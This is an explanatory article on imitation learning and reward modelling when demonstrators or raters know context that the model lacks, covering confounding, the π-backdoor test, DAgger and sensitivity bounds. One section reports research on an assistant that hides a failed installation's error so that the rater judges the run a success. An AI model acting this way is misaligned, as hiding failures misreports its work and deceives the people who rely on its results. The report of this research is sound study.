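# Learning from demonstrations and ratings by people who see what the model cannot

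## How missing information enters demonstrations and ratings

Many AI systems learn from records of what people did or preferred. In a demonstration, a person performs a task, such as driving a car, steering a robot arm or treating a patient, while a computer logs the situation and the person's actions. In a rating, a person judges outputs, for example by marking the better of two chatbot answers. In both cases, the person often knows something that isn't recorded.

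Hidden context is information that a demonstrator or rater had when choosing but that the model does not receive. In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) describe a driver who reacts to a horn, while the training data contain only camera images. Similarly, a person comparing two answers opens a web page that one of them cites, finds no support there and picks the other, but the training data contain only the two texts and the choice. Hidden context is common. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) remark in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* that experts often have sensors or context that the learner lacks, and epidemiologists have struggled for decades with treatment choices that doctors made for reasons missing from the chart.

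Some hidden context is harmless and some makes the data badly misleading. Telling these apart takes a little vocabulary.

### Copying, scoring and evaluating

A policy π(a | x) gives the probability of taking action a in observed situation x. Imitation learning trains a policy to act as the recorded people acted, without access to the reward they were pursuing. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) divide imitation learning into behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation, then takes that action. Inverse reinforcement learning first looks for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would be the best possible, then trains a policy to maximise it. With some prior knowledge of what the reward looks like, inverse reinforcement learning can outperform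 the demonstrator. The usual guarantees for both methods assume that the learner observes what the demonstrator observed.

Ratings normally go into a reward model, which scores outputs and serves as the target for further training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual dataset as a list of triples, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. To get from triples to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it, every item has a positive strength p, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r gives, for two responses y and y′ to the same prompt,

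P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the scores are equal, the judge is equally likely to prefer either option. If y scores 1 point higher, the judge prefers it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Only differences between scores matter here, since adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. The formula also has no term for what the rater knew. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that labellers judge preferences under time pressure and particular instructions, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

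Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made by someone else to estimate how well a new policy would do. It is most useful where trying the new policy would be impractical or unethical. The 2025 thesis *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* starts with a log of situations x, actions a and outcomes from a behaviour policy π_b, and a target policy π that nobody has run yet. A standard estimate multiplies each recorded outcome by π(a | x) / π_b(a | x) and takes the average, so an outcome counts double if the new policy would choose that action twice as often. This works if cases that look alike in the log differ only by chance, whichever action the person chose, but hidden context breaks that condition.

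### Seeing an action succeed and making it happen

Suppose that doctors reserve a harsh drug for patients who look strong enough to bear it. Their records will show that patients who took it did well, even if the drug does nothing to help. If doctors then gave the drug to every patient, the results would be worse than the records suggest.

Statisticians make this precise with potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome that would follow action 1 in a given case, and Y(0) is the outcome that would follow action 0. (A capital Y is an outcome; a small y remains a response to a prompt.) For each case, the log contains only the outcome of the action the person took. The average of Y(1) over all cases is the average outcome if everybody got action 1. The average recorded outcome among cases where the person chose action 1 describes only those cases, and the person may have picked them for a reason.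 The first average is commonly written with P(Y | do(A = 1)) and the second with P(Y | A = 1). Bareinboim and colleagues call the corresponding activities "doing" and "seeing".

Ratings fit the same scheme. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) assume that each rater has a potential verdict on every possible prompt and pair of responses, including pairs the rater never saw. A reward model has to predict those missing verdicts.

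A causal diagram shows when seeing and doing part ways. Each arrow means "has a direct influence on".

```
          hidden context U
            /          \
           v            v
      action A  ---->  outcome Y
```

The arrow from A to Y represents the effect a planner wants to know. The path from A back through U to Y also makes actions and outcomes correlate in the log, and it disappears once something other than the person picks the action. In a dataset of ratings, A is the prompt and the pair of responses, and Y is the verdict.

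*Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains what may be the smallest example of the problem. A fair coin U lands on 0 or 1. The expert sees it and chooses action 0 or 1. The reward is 1 if the action differs from the coin and 0 otherwise, so the expert always chooses the opposite of what the coin shows.

| Coin | Y(0), reward for action 0 | Y(1), reward for action 1 | Expert's action | Reward received |
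|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The expert scores 1 every time. An imitator who never sees the coin perfectly copies the expert's frequencies, playing each action half the time, and scores 0.5 on average.

The imitator lacks the expert's information about the coin. Every policy that ignores the coin scores 0.5, so copying was no worse than the alternatives, and no other way of using the log could have done better. If the log also contains rewards, it misleads as well, because both actions succeeded every time the expert chose them. For the policy "always play 1", the reweighting estimate counts the records with action 1 twice and drops the rest. It gives an average reward of 1, but the true average is 0.5 (own arithmetic, from Ruan and colleagues' set-up). A longer log would make the analyst more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

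The coin is an extreme case partly because the expert obeys it completely. If the expert played the opposite of the coin only 60% of the time, and matched it otherwise, the log would show a success rate of 0.6 for either action, when the true rate is 0.5 (own arithmetic). How large the error can be therefore depends on how heavily the person relied on the hidden context, and the limit Γ in a sensitivity analysis caps that reliance.

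Second, nothing else in the data reveals the coin. In Kumor and colleagues' toy model, by contrast, the positions of the cars in front, behind and to the side determine whether the driver hears a horn. A learner with cameras on all of them can work out what the driver heard and match the driver's perfect score without a microphone. Without the side camera, every policy scores 0.5.

### Which missing information confounds

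Hidden confounding occurs when hidden context affects both what someone chose or compared and how it turned out or was judged. In the diagram, U is a confounder only if both of its arrows are present.

Missing context is not a confounder if it affects the outcome only through the choice. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, consider drone footage of a motorway that records the positions and speeds of the cars but misses the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind is watching. If the light affects the driver's action but has no direct effect on the reward, a policy that copies the driver's action frequencies in each recorded situation does as well as the driver on average. Bareinboim and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a driver accelerates 90% of the time because of random operating error. A copy that accelerates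 90% of the time earns the same expected reward.

Missing information can make learning harder in practice, because the demonstrator's actions look noisier to the learner than they were. A recent robot study gives some idea of how much this matters. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) had 18 novices steer a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. Some saw the hand's real shape, and others saw it as a set of points. The novices who saw points with the thumb and index finger emphasised succeeded in 441 of 600 trials, against 320 for the real shape. Yet their demonstrations produced the weakest of the three novice-trained policies when the policy observed a cloud of depth points (46.3% success), and the strongest when it observed the same hand points as the operators (57.3%). Demonstrations from operators who saw every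 point emphasised gained at most 0.7 percentage points from the same change in what the policy observed.

This is decent evidence that the operator's view and the policy's inputs should match, but weaker evidence about missing information itself, because the two policies also had different network designs and the first received joint angles from which it could in principle have computed the hand points.

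If the other arrow is removed, so that the context affects only the outcome or the judgement, there is again no confounding. The rater who opens a cited page is in this position if a computer assigns prompts and responses at random, because what the rater finds on the page changes the verdict but not which pair came up. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the result heterogeneity. Verdicts vary for reasons the model cannot see, but the recorded average for a pair is still the right average for that population of raters.

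Averaging over hidden context can still be misleading. Siththaranjan and colleagues, cited by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, showed that it amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the alternatives overall. Under this rule, one response can rank above another even when most raters prefer the second.

Bareinboim and colleagues return to the motorway example and let the front car's braking influence both the gap between the cars and the following driver's action, which makes the braking a confounder. The equations are then the same as in the coin game, and the imitator earns half of the driver's reward.

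Missing information probably enters ratings most often because people write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine a chatbot whose users include medical experts, who ask about niche topics and like answers full of jargon. A reward model trained without information about who gave the ratings will learn that people who ask such questions like jargon, so a worried patient who asks one will get an answer written for a specialist.

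In the same paper, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a version of this on HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, each on their own sort of prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added synthetic labels that judged each sort of prompt by the other objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used this enlarged collection to train reward models on data where objective and prompt type always went together, then tested them on the mismatched combinations. Accuracy fell to just under 55%, compared with 50% for guessing, and rose as they added more mismatched examples to the training data. The test was, if anything, lenient, because the models received each rater's objective as an input, and real datasets seldom record it.

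Noise that the expert did not see either is the awkward case. Strictly it is not hidden context, since nobody had it when choosing. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use airline tickets as their example. Pricing experts set a profit margin, knowing about seasons and events that the dataset omits. Operating costs, which the experts do not know at that moment, then get added to the price. So the recorded price is the intended one plus noise:

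a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t) + ε_t,

where π_E is the expert's policy, s_t the recorded state at time t, u_t the hidden context and ε_t the noise. Behaviour cloning learns the average recorded action after a given history h_t, which splits into two parts:

E[a_t | h_t] = E[π_E(s_t, u_t) | h_t] + E[ε_t | h_t].

The left-hand term of the sum is the best available guess at what the expert intended. If the noise is independent at each step, the other term is zero and the noise averages out. But if high fuel costs last for weeks, they have already affected earlier prices and the market's response to them, so the history helps predict today's noise. The other term is then nonzero, and the clone reproduces cost swings as if they were pricing decisions. Unseen noise therefore confounds when it affects both the recorded actions and the states that the learner conditions on.

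The 2026 thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* calls missing information that the expert saw "privileged information" and missing information that the expert did not see "confounding noise". The difference matters to anyone planning to collect more data, because experts can be asked only about what they saw. A driver can answer a question about a horn they heard, but no expert can report costs that were unknown at the time, though the accounts may reveal them later.

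Real problems can mix the two. Tagor and colleagues simulate an ant-shaped robot crossing a maze in a wind that the data do not record. The expert knows which way the robot faces, but the imitator has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. During training, the same gusts cause both easterly readings and right turns, and an imitator that uses the compass learns the pattern. When the wind changes, the imitator turns into walls. Ordinary imitation methods had success rates near zero on these mazes. The designers added the confounding on purpose and changed conditions between training and test, so the result shows how severe the failure can be but gives little evidence of how common it is. The failure came through an extra input, and leaving the compass out of the policy would have helped.

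### Raters who see less than the model

The people discussed so far know more than the model, but there is a separate literature on the reverse case. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study raters who see only part of what the AI system did. In their example, an assistant tries to install software, the installation fails, and the assistant redirects the error message so that the user never sees it. A user who assumes that no error message means success will rate that run above an honest one, and training then rewards hiding errors. Lang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, if a policy falls short of the true optimum because it maximises how good things look to the rater, it must make its results seem better than they are, sacrifice real performance to make a good impression, or do both. The rater's judgement is wrong in this case, and the natural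 fix is to show the rater more. When the rater knows more than the model, the judgement may be sound, and the error arises when a model learns from it without the facts behind it. Both problems can affect the same rater, who might check a citation that the reward model never sees but miss a failed command that the assistant hid.

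## Deciding whether the demonstrations can still be copied

Demonstrations usually come without rewards, so nobody can compute from them how well a given policy would do. The most one can ask for is a guarantee that a copy will do as well as the demonstrator, whatever the reward was. Zhang and colleagues call a task imitable if the records determine a policy π for which

P(Y | do(π)) = P(Y)

in every possible world that fits the causal diagram. P(Y) is the distribution of the demonstrator's rewards, and P(Y | do(π)) is the distribution once the policy takes over. Behaviour cloning meets this standard if the policy receives everything that influenced the demonstrator's choice. If it doesn't, the answer depends on how the hidden context connects to everything else.

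### Reading the answer off a diagram

Take a set Z of recorded variables that the policy could use as inputs, and delete every arrow that leads out of the action A. Z satisfies the π-backdoor criterion if it blocks every remaining path between A and the reward Y:

(A ⊥ Y | Z) in the diagram without the arrows out of A,

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Deleting those arrows removes the action's own effect, so any open path that remains lets action and reward correlate for some other reason.

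Including a variable in Z normally blocks the paths that run through it. The exception is a variable that two arrows on the path both point into. Such a path is already blocked, and including the variable, or anything it influences, opens it. For example, rain and a lawn sprinkler may be unrelated, but once you know that the grass is wet, learning that it did not rain makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on.

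Zhang and colleagues prove that a single action is imitable if and only if some Z passes this test, and that the policy to use is then π(a | z) = P(a | z), the demonstrator's action frequencies given Z. The reason takes one line:

P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(z) P(a | z) P(y | do(a), z) = Σ P(z) P(a | z) P(y | a, z) = P(y),

with the sums running over all values of a and z. The criterion is what allows the swap of do(a) for a in the middle.

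In Kumor and colleagues' diagram of a driver who reacts to a horn, the cars in front, behind and to the side influence both the horn and the reward, and the horn influences only the driver's action. Every path from action to reward therefore goes back through the horn to one of the three cars and on to the reward. If cameras show all three cars, Z blocks every path, but without the side camera, the path through the side car stays open and the test fails.

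Zhang and colleagues' driving example, the unrecorded tail light, fails in a simpler way if the light also affects the reward, because no recorded variable can block the path from the action back to the light and on to the reward.

*Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) shows that it is enough to test one Z, the set of available inputs that influence the action or the reward, directly or through other variables, because if this set fails, every other possible Z fails too.

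Giving the policy every recorded variable is common practice, but it can be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues added the braking of a car on the left to drone recordings of motorway traffic. Both the unseen tail light and the weather influenced that braking, and the weather also affected the reward. Like the wet grass, the left car's braking has two arrows pointing into it, so using it as an input opens a path between its two causes. A policy that used only the front car's speed reproduced the expert's reward distribution almost exactly, at a distance of 0.0018. When the policy also used the left car's braking, the distance was 0.2937. Jamshidi and colleagues' rule excludes the left car's braking because it influences neither the action nor the reward.

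### When the test fails

If the test fails, there is at least one world consistent with the diagram in which no imitator can succeed. Imitation may still be possible in the actual world, and there are a few ways to find out.

Sometimes the recorded data are enough to work around hidden context that influences both action and outcome. If the action affects the outcome only through a recorded intermediate step, the effect of each action can be calculated from the data with the front-door formula, and one can look for a policy whose results match the expert's. In a numerical example by Zhang and colleagues, the expert succeeds 82% of the time, and so does a policy that always takes action 0. A clone that copies the expert's action frequencies succeeds only about 70% of the time (own arithmetic, from their set-up). The best available imitator may therefore behave quite unlike the expert. If the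 log doesn't include the outcome, a recorded variable that carries all of the action's influence on the outcome can be used in its place.

The diagram may also be too pessimistic because some arrows are active only in some situations. Jamshidi and colleagues give the example of driving records that omit the speed limit. The limit affects both how fast people drive and how good their driving is, so the test fails. In heavy traffic, though, drivers go as fast as the queue allows and the limit has no influence on them, so their behaviour there is safe to copy. For the whole task to be imitable, each such situation must pass the π-backdoor test on its own. Deciding the general question is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Still, someone with such records could deploy a copy in the situations that pass and keep a human in charge of the rest.

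Where none of this works, some algorithms train the imitator against the worst case that the records allow.

### Several actions in a row

Most demonstrations contain many actions, and an early mistake changes what the policy faces later. Kumor and colleagues extend the test by working backwards from the last action. For each action A_i, they redraw the diagram so that the imitator, rather than the expert, takes all the later actions. Then one of two things must hold:

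- the chosen inputs Z_i block every path between A_i and Y once the arrows out of A_i are gone; or
- A_i no longer has any influence on Y.

They prove that this sequential π-backdoor criterion is both necessary and sufficient, and give an algorithm that finds suitable inputs in polynomial time. The second condition covers tasks in which a later action can repair an earlier one. A first action taken without the hidden context may be wrong, but the mistake doesn't affect the outcome if the second action overrides the first and relies on something recorded between them. Testing each action separately would reject such a task.

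Hidden context barely mattered when Kumor and colleagues tested imitation in random toy models. They drew 10,000 models for each of four small diagrams and cloned the expert with different sets of inputs. When they used their criterion to choose the inputs, the average gap between expert and imitator was about 0.04%, no more than sampling error. The gap reached 0.26% when they used every recorded variable as an input, and it was 0.19% on the diagram that failed the test. Hidden context can be ruinous when the reward depends on it in just the wrong way, as in the hidden-coin game, where the imitator loses half of the expert's reward. Neither extreme is a good guide to a real task, so it helps to measure how strong the hidden influence is.

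### Does the context change the reward or the dynamics?

Sometimes the hidden context is missing only from the records. A hospital may have started logging a vital sign last year, so a new policy can use it even though the old demonstrations don't contain it. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) study this situation in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*. In their set-up, a context is drawn at the start of each episode and stays fixed throughout. The expert saw the context and acted optimally. The learner also sees the context when acting, and can practise in the environment without receiving rewards. But the records don't include the contexts, so the learner must work out what the expert did in each one.

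The records show how often the expert took each action in each state, averaged over contexts. Many policies may produce the same averages. Tennenholtz and colleagues call these policies the ambiguity set and prove that, without further information, any of them could be optimal. A learner can still do better than the worst of them, on average, by picking one at random at the start of each episode. If a share α of the set is optimal, the expected value is at least α times the optimal value plus (1 − α) times the worst value in the set.

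The problem is worse if the mix of contexts in the records differs from the mix at deployment in an unknown way. Suppose that a carer helps patients dress, and that each patient has one stiff arm (own example). The records show only that the carer began with the left arm 60% of the time. A robot that can see which arm is stiff takes over, and 60% of its patients have a stiff left arm. If the same share of the carer's patients did, the records fit a carer who always started with the stiff arm. But if only 40% of the carer's patients had a stiff left arm, the same records fit a carer who always started with the other arm. These two policies disagree for every patient, so a robot that copies the wrong one will start with the wrong arm every time.

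Tennenholtz and colleagues' impossibility theorem concerns the case where the context does not affect how states change and there are at least as many contexts as actions. In that case, there are two expert policies that we cannot tell apart using the records, and each could be the best or worst possible policy depending on the reward. More demonstrations of the same sort do not help, because they contain no information about the context.

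Tennenholtz and colleagues' possibility theorem covers the opposite case, in which the context affects how states change but the reward depends only on recorded states and actions. Write d(s, a) for how often a policy visits state s and takes action a. Its average reward is Σ d(s, a) r(s, a), so any policy that matches the expert's frequencies also matches the expert's average reward, even if nobody knows r. They conclude that every policy in the ambiguity set is optimal, provided that every context that occurs at deployment also occurred in the expert's data.

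That conclusion is slightly too strong when the mix of contexts has shifted. A policy that matches the expert's frequencies gets the reward the expert got on the recorded cases, but the new cases may be easier, so a higher reward may be possible. Suppose half of the recorded patients were treatable, and the expert treated and cured exactly those. At deployment 90% of patients are treatable, 50% with one visible condition and 40% with another. A policy that treats only the first group matches the records perfectly but leaves the other 40% uncured (own example). The theorem still supports a weaker practical conclusion, that if the context affects only the dynamics, any policy that matches the records does no worse than the expert did in them.

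If the learner also receives rewards while practising, the problem becomes much easier. Tennenholtz and colleagues give an algorithm that resamples the expert's episodes to resemble the current mix of contexts and uses them as a guide alongside the reward. They prove that it converges to an optimal policy even under an arbitrary shift, because misleading demonstrations can no longer override the reward.

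### Can the history reveal the context?

A policy that never sees the context may still be able to infer it if the context affects what happens next. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car whose sensors miss a stop sign. After a few moments of seeing all the other cars slow down, the car has good reason to slow down too. This only works if the context lasts long enough to leave evidence. If a horn matters for only an instant and leaves no trace in later camera images, the policy cannot infer it from the history.

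In practice, a policy often just repeats its last action when it is trained in the obvious way, by cloning the expert with the whole history of states and actions as input. For example, a car that has begun to turn keeps turning and drives in circles.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to the trained policy treating its own past actions as if an expert had chosen them. During training, every action in the history came from an expert who knew the context, so each action was evidence about it. When the policy runs, it produces the actions itself without access to the context, so they contain no new information about it.

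Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, write the mistake as an equation. A cloned policy in effect estimates the context c from a history by

P(c | history) ∝ P(c) · Π π_E(a_i | s_i, c) · P(s_(i+1) | s_i, a_i, c),

where π_E is the expert's policy and the product Π runs over the steps so far. The correct estimate leaves out the factor π_E(a_i | s_i, c), because the expert did not choose those actions. What the policy may learn from is the last factor, the way the world responded.

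The test used a game with five levers. One lever is correct for the whole episode, and the expert knows which. After each pull, the player sees a plus or a minus, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and the signal is right 80% of the time. A learner pulls a lever at random and sees a minus. The odds that this lever is correct, compared with any other, should fall to a quarter of what they were. But an expert is 36 times as likely to pull the correct lever as any particular wrong one (90% against 2.5%). A learner that treats its own pull as an expert's therefore multiplies the odds by 36 × ¼ = 9 (own arithmetic), and becomes more confident in the lever despite the minus, even if the lever is wrong.

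In such cases the cloned policy stuck with its first random choice and was right 20% of the time, even after 2,000 steps of feedback. A learner that treated its own actions correctly matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information. Cloning also worked in some settings, but small changes in the two error rates could turn success into complete failure. Cloning was safer when the expert was less reliable. If the expert is right only half the time, a pull multiplies the odds on that choice by 4, and a minus from a signal that is right 90% of the time divides them by 9, so the cloned policy moves on to another choice (own arithmetic).

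Interaction fixes the problem because the learner then trains on histories it produced itself. One method, DAgger, runs the learner's current policy, records what the expert says they would have done in the situations it reached, and adds these answers to the training data. Other methods need nothing further from the expert. They run the learner in the real environment or a simulator and train it to bring its overall behaviour closer to the recorded behaviour.

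Swamy and colleagues prove that the difference persists in long episodes. For a learner trained with DAgger, the average shortfall from the expert approaches at most

ε · H,

where ε is the error that remains after a long history and H is the cost of recovering from a single mistake. If the history eventually reveals the context, ε goes to zero and so does the shortfall. The corresponding bound for cloning adds up the errors from every step, including the early ones that no learner could have avoided, and for some problems no better bound is possible. The guarantee needs a context that the history can reveal and mistakes that the learner can recover from. Driving off a cliff before the evidence comes in does not qualify.

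Their experiments with simulated robots are consistent with this, though each used only four runs. One robot had to run at a target speed that only the expert knew, while the learner was told whether it was going too fast or too slow. A cloned policy performed worse when given the last five time steps than when given only the current one. The policy trained with DAgger had no such sharp decline, and in the long run it predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without it.

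DAgger requires an expert who is available during training and knows the hidden context in the situations the learner gets into. A doctor looking at an old chart may no longer remember how the patient looked, so it would be better to ask the doctor while the patient is still in the room.

### Noise that the expert did not see

So far, the missing information has been something the expert knew, but Shao and colleagues also deal with noise that nobody saw at the time, such as the operating costs in the airline example. An expert who can still be questioned could say what they meant to do, but many fields have no such expert. The method therefore works on fixed demonstrations and uses old history to separate the expert's intentions from the noise.

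The idea comes from economics, where an instrument is a variable that shifts the input to a relationship without being connected to the hidden noise. Suppose today's state is s = z + ε, where z comes from the distant past and ε is recent noise (own arithmetic). The expert's rule is to take action 2s, but the same noise is added to the action, so the recorded action is a = 2s + ε. If z and ε are independent and have equal variance, an ordinary regression of a on s gives a slope of 2.5, because it attributes part of the noise to the expert's rule. The instrument here is z. When z is one unit higher, s is on average one unit higher and a is two units higher, so dividing the change in a by the change in s gives the correct slope, 2.

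Shao and colleagues apply this to whole histories. They look for a policy π_h that satisfies

E[a_t − π_h(h_t) | h_(t−k)] = 0,

where h_t is the history up to now and h_(t−k) is the history up to k steps ago. In words, the policy's errors should average out to zero whatever the distant past looked like. Two assumptions make this work. The noise must be independent of the noise k steps earlier, and it must simply add to the action that the expert intended. If it enters in some other way, the data generally give only upper and lower limits.

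If k is too small, the old history still contains some of the noise, but if k is too large, the estimate becomes unreliable because the distant past is only weakly related to the present. In a toy version of the airline problem and in simulated robot tasks, the algorithm outperformed earlier causal methods.

The method recovers only the best guess at what the expert intended, given the history, and cannot restore hidden context that left no trace. Swamy and colleagues' warning still applies, because the history the policy reads will contain its own actions once it runs. An instrument removes noise from the demonstrations but gives the learner no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

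### How the methods hold up on longer tasks

Passing a graphical test guarantees success only with unlimited data and perfect learning. Tagor and colleagues' confounded mazes give a better idea of how much of that success remains in practice. Besides the ant-shaped robot with its wind-disturbed compass, the researchers simulate a humanoid robot that walks through mazes during earth tremors, with a vibration sensor as the misleading input. The causal methods leave out the compass or the vibration sensor, while the ordinary methods use every input.

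Causal cloning is behaviour cloning with the corrected inputs. Causal GAIL, another earlier method, trains a second network to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the imitator when the network mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. In the two new methods, Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn, the learner acts in the environment and learns the long-run value of each action. SQIL gives a reward of 1 for each recorded expert step and 0 for each of the learner's own steps, which steers the learner back towards situations the expert visited. The table shows how often each method reached the goal.

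| Method | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6% | 55.9% | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| Causal cloning | 77.9% | 39.8% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| Causal GAIL | 74.1% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Causal SQIL (new) | 90.7% | 45.0% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Causal IQ-Learn (new) | 84.3% | 58.9% | 19.1% | 3.0% |
| Best ordinary method | 0% | 0% | 5.4% | 5.0% |

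Causal cloning achieves 88.9% of the expert's performance on the medium ant maze, 71.2% on the large ant maze and 30.8% on the medium humanoid maze. It gets the same kind of correct inputs in all three, but the number of steps grows, so small errors can accumulate until the robot is somewhere the expert never went. The new methods hold up better, but they need to practise in the environment, which is impossible for someone who has only a hospital's old records. The large humanoid maze is a poor test of any of these methods, because even the expert nearly always fails it.

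Even with confounding present during training, ordinary methods earned nearly the same returns as the causal methods as long as the wind behaved as it had in the demonstrations. They sometimes seemed better, because the compass did help to predict the expert's actions. When the wind changed, their returns collapsed. The inputs therefore have to be tested under changed conditions, since a good score on held-out demonstrations, or even in a trial under the original conditions, is no evidence that they are safe.

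The size of the disturbance also matters, and a mildly misleading input can be worth keeping on a short task but harmful on a long one. When Tagor and colleagues reduced the compass error to 15% of its full strength, three of the four ordinary methods solved the medium ant maze about 80% of the time, close to the causal methods. At 50% strength, two of those three fell to 0% and the third to 40%. On the large maze, even with the 15% error, the best ordinary method succeeded only 21.2% of the time, compared with 51.8% for Causal SQIL.

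Strictly speaking, the ant mazes fail the imitability test because the imitator never sees which way the robot is facing, but the remaining inputs were informative enough for it to come close to the expert's performance. The diagram was useful here mainly for choosing which inputs to drop.

All of this assumes that the diagram is correct. Tagor and colleagues built their mazes, so they knew every arrow. With real records, the arrows come from experts or further analysis, and a single missing arrow from a hidden cause to the action can make the chosen inputs wrong. Using only the last few steps of a long task, as their shortcut does, cuts hours of computation to seconds but also assumes that hidden influences fade quickly. That is plausible for a gust of wind but less so for a chronic illness. A sensible precaution is to draw every diagram that people who know the task consider plausible,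 and trust the copy only if its inputs pass in all of them.

### Answers written from knowledge the model lacks

Language models learn by imitation too. Swamy lists internet text as an example of expert demonstrations, and developers usually then fine-tune a model on questions with answers written by people. The writers may know or look up things that the model has no way of knowing.

In the diagram, the hidden context is the fact itself, which influences what the writer wrote and determines whether an answer is correct. If the model already learned the fact in earlier training, the fact is in effect one of its inputs and the answer is safe to copy. Otherwise the path stays open and the π-backdoor test fails. The same dataset can therefore be fine for some questions and harmful for others, depending on what the model has already learned.

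In the hidden-coin game, every available policy did equally badly. A language model, however, can say that it doesn't know. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that guesses among ten equally likely answers earns −0.8 points on average (own arithmetic), so it should decline to answer. But the writers of the demonstrations knew the answers and never declined, so a model that copies them faithfully learns to answer with the same confidence even though it lacks their information.

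A wrong guess can then lead to more errors. The model reads its own earlier words when it writes the next ones, and in its training data, a precise date or study title usually came from someone who had reason to write it. After inventing a title, a model may therefore go on to describe the study's findings. This is the same error as pulling the wrong lever again. Ortega and colleagues described it with the use of such sequence models in mind, and they note that it disappears when there is no hidden confounder and may have little effect in many domains.

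Two experiments support the first part of this account, the effect of teaching a model answers it did not know. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) sorted questions by whether a model could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of the two kinds. The model learned the unfamiliar facts slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some it could answer before. Stopping the training early avoided much of this damage. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace et al., 2024) found that a model tends to respond to unfamiliar questions the way its unfamiliar training examples did, whether by answering confidently or by admitting ignorance. Both experiments used models that are now old, so the direction of these effects is more likely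 to hold for newer models than their size.

This suggests that someone about to fine-tune a model can check the demonstrations without a causal diagram, by asking the model each question several times before training. If the model never answers a question correctly, the written answer probably relies on something the model lacks. One can then add the missing source to the prompt or replace the answer with an admission of ignorance. Adding the source is better if the deployed model will also be able to look things up. If it won't, training it with sources would only recreate the mismatch.

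## Bounding the outcome of a single decision

If the records include outcomes as well as actions, an analyst can work out how much hidden context might have distorted the results. Epidemiologists first did this in the dispute over smoking. By the late 1950s, many studies had found much more lung cancer among smokers, but sceptics such as the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that an inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted in 2009), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied by calculating how strong such a trait would have to be to explain the difference.

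Suppose that smoking has no effect on cancer, that a share p_1 of smokers and a smaller share p_0 of non-smokers have the trait, and that the risk of cancer is r_1 with the trait and r_0 without it. The risk ratio, which is the risk among smokers divided by the risk among non-smokers, is then

RR = (r_0 + (r_1 − r_0) p_1) / (r_0 + (r_1 − r_0) p_0) ≤ p_1 / p_0.

The inequality holds because adding the same amount, r_0, to the top and bottom of a fraction above 1 brings it closer to 1. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody knew of such a trait, and Cornfield and colleagues concluded that confounding could not explain the association.

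Few effects are that large. Suppose a person chose action 1 in half of all cases and action 0 in the other half, and that 80% of the cases with action 1 succeeded, compared with 60% of those with action 0 (own example). The risk ratio is 1.33, so a hidden trait could explain the whole difference if it were a third more common among the cases that got action 1. Many things a doctor notices at the bedside could meet that condition.

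### The E-value

Cornfield's argument assumes a single yes-or-no trait, and it only covers the possibility that the true effect is zero. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, removed both restrictions. They describe the hidden context, whatever it consists of, by two numbers. R_A is the largest factor by which any hidden category is more common under one action than under the other. R_Y is the largest factor by which hidden context changes the probability of the outcome among cases with the same action. They prove that

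true RR ≥ observed RR / B, where B = R_A R_Y / (R_A + R_Y − 1).

For example, an observed risk ratio might be 2.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 3.1. If R_A and R_Y are both 2, then B is 1.33 and the true ratio is at least 1.58, with an interval from 1.05 to 2.33. If they are 2.5 and 3.5, the lower bound falls to 1.20 and its interval includes 1. As R_Y grows without limit, B approaches R_A, which recovers Cornfield's inequality.

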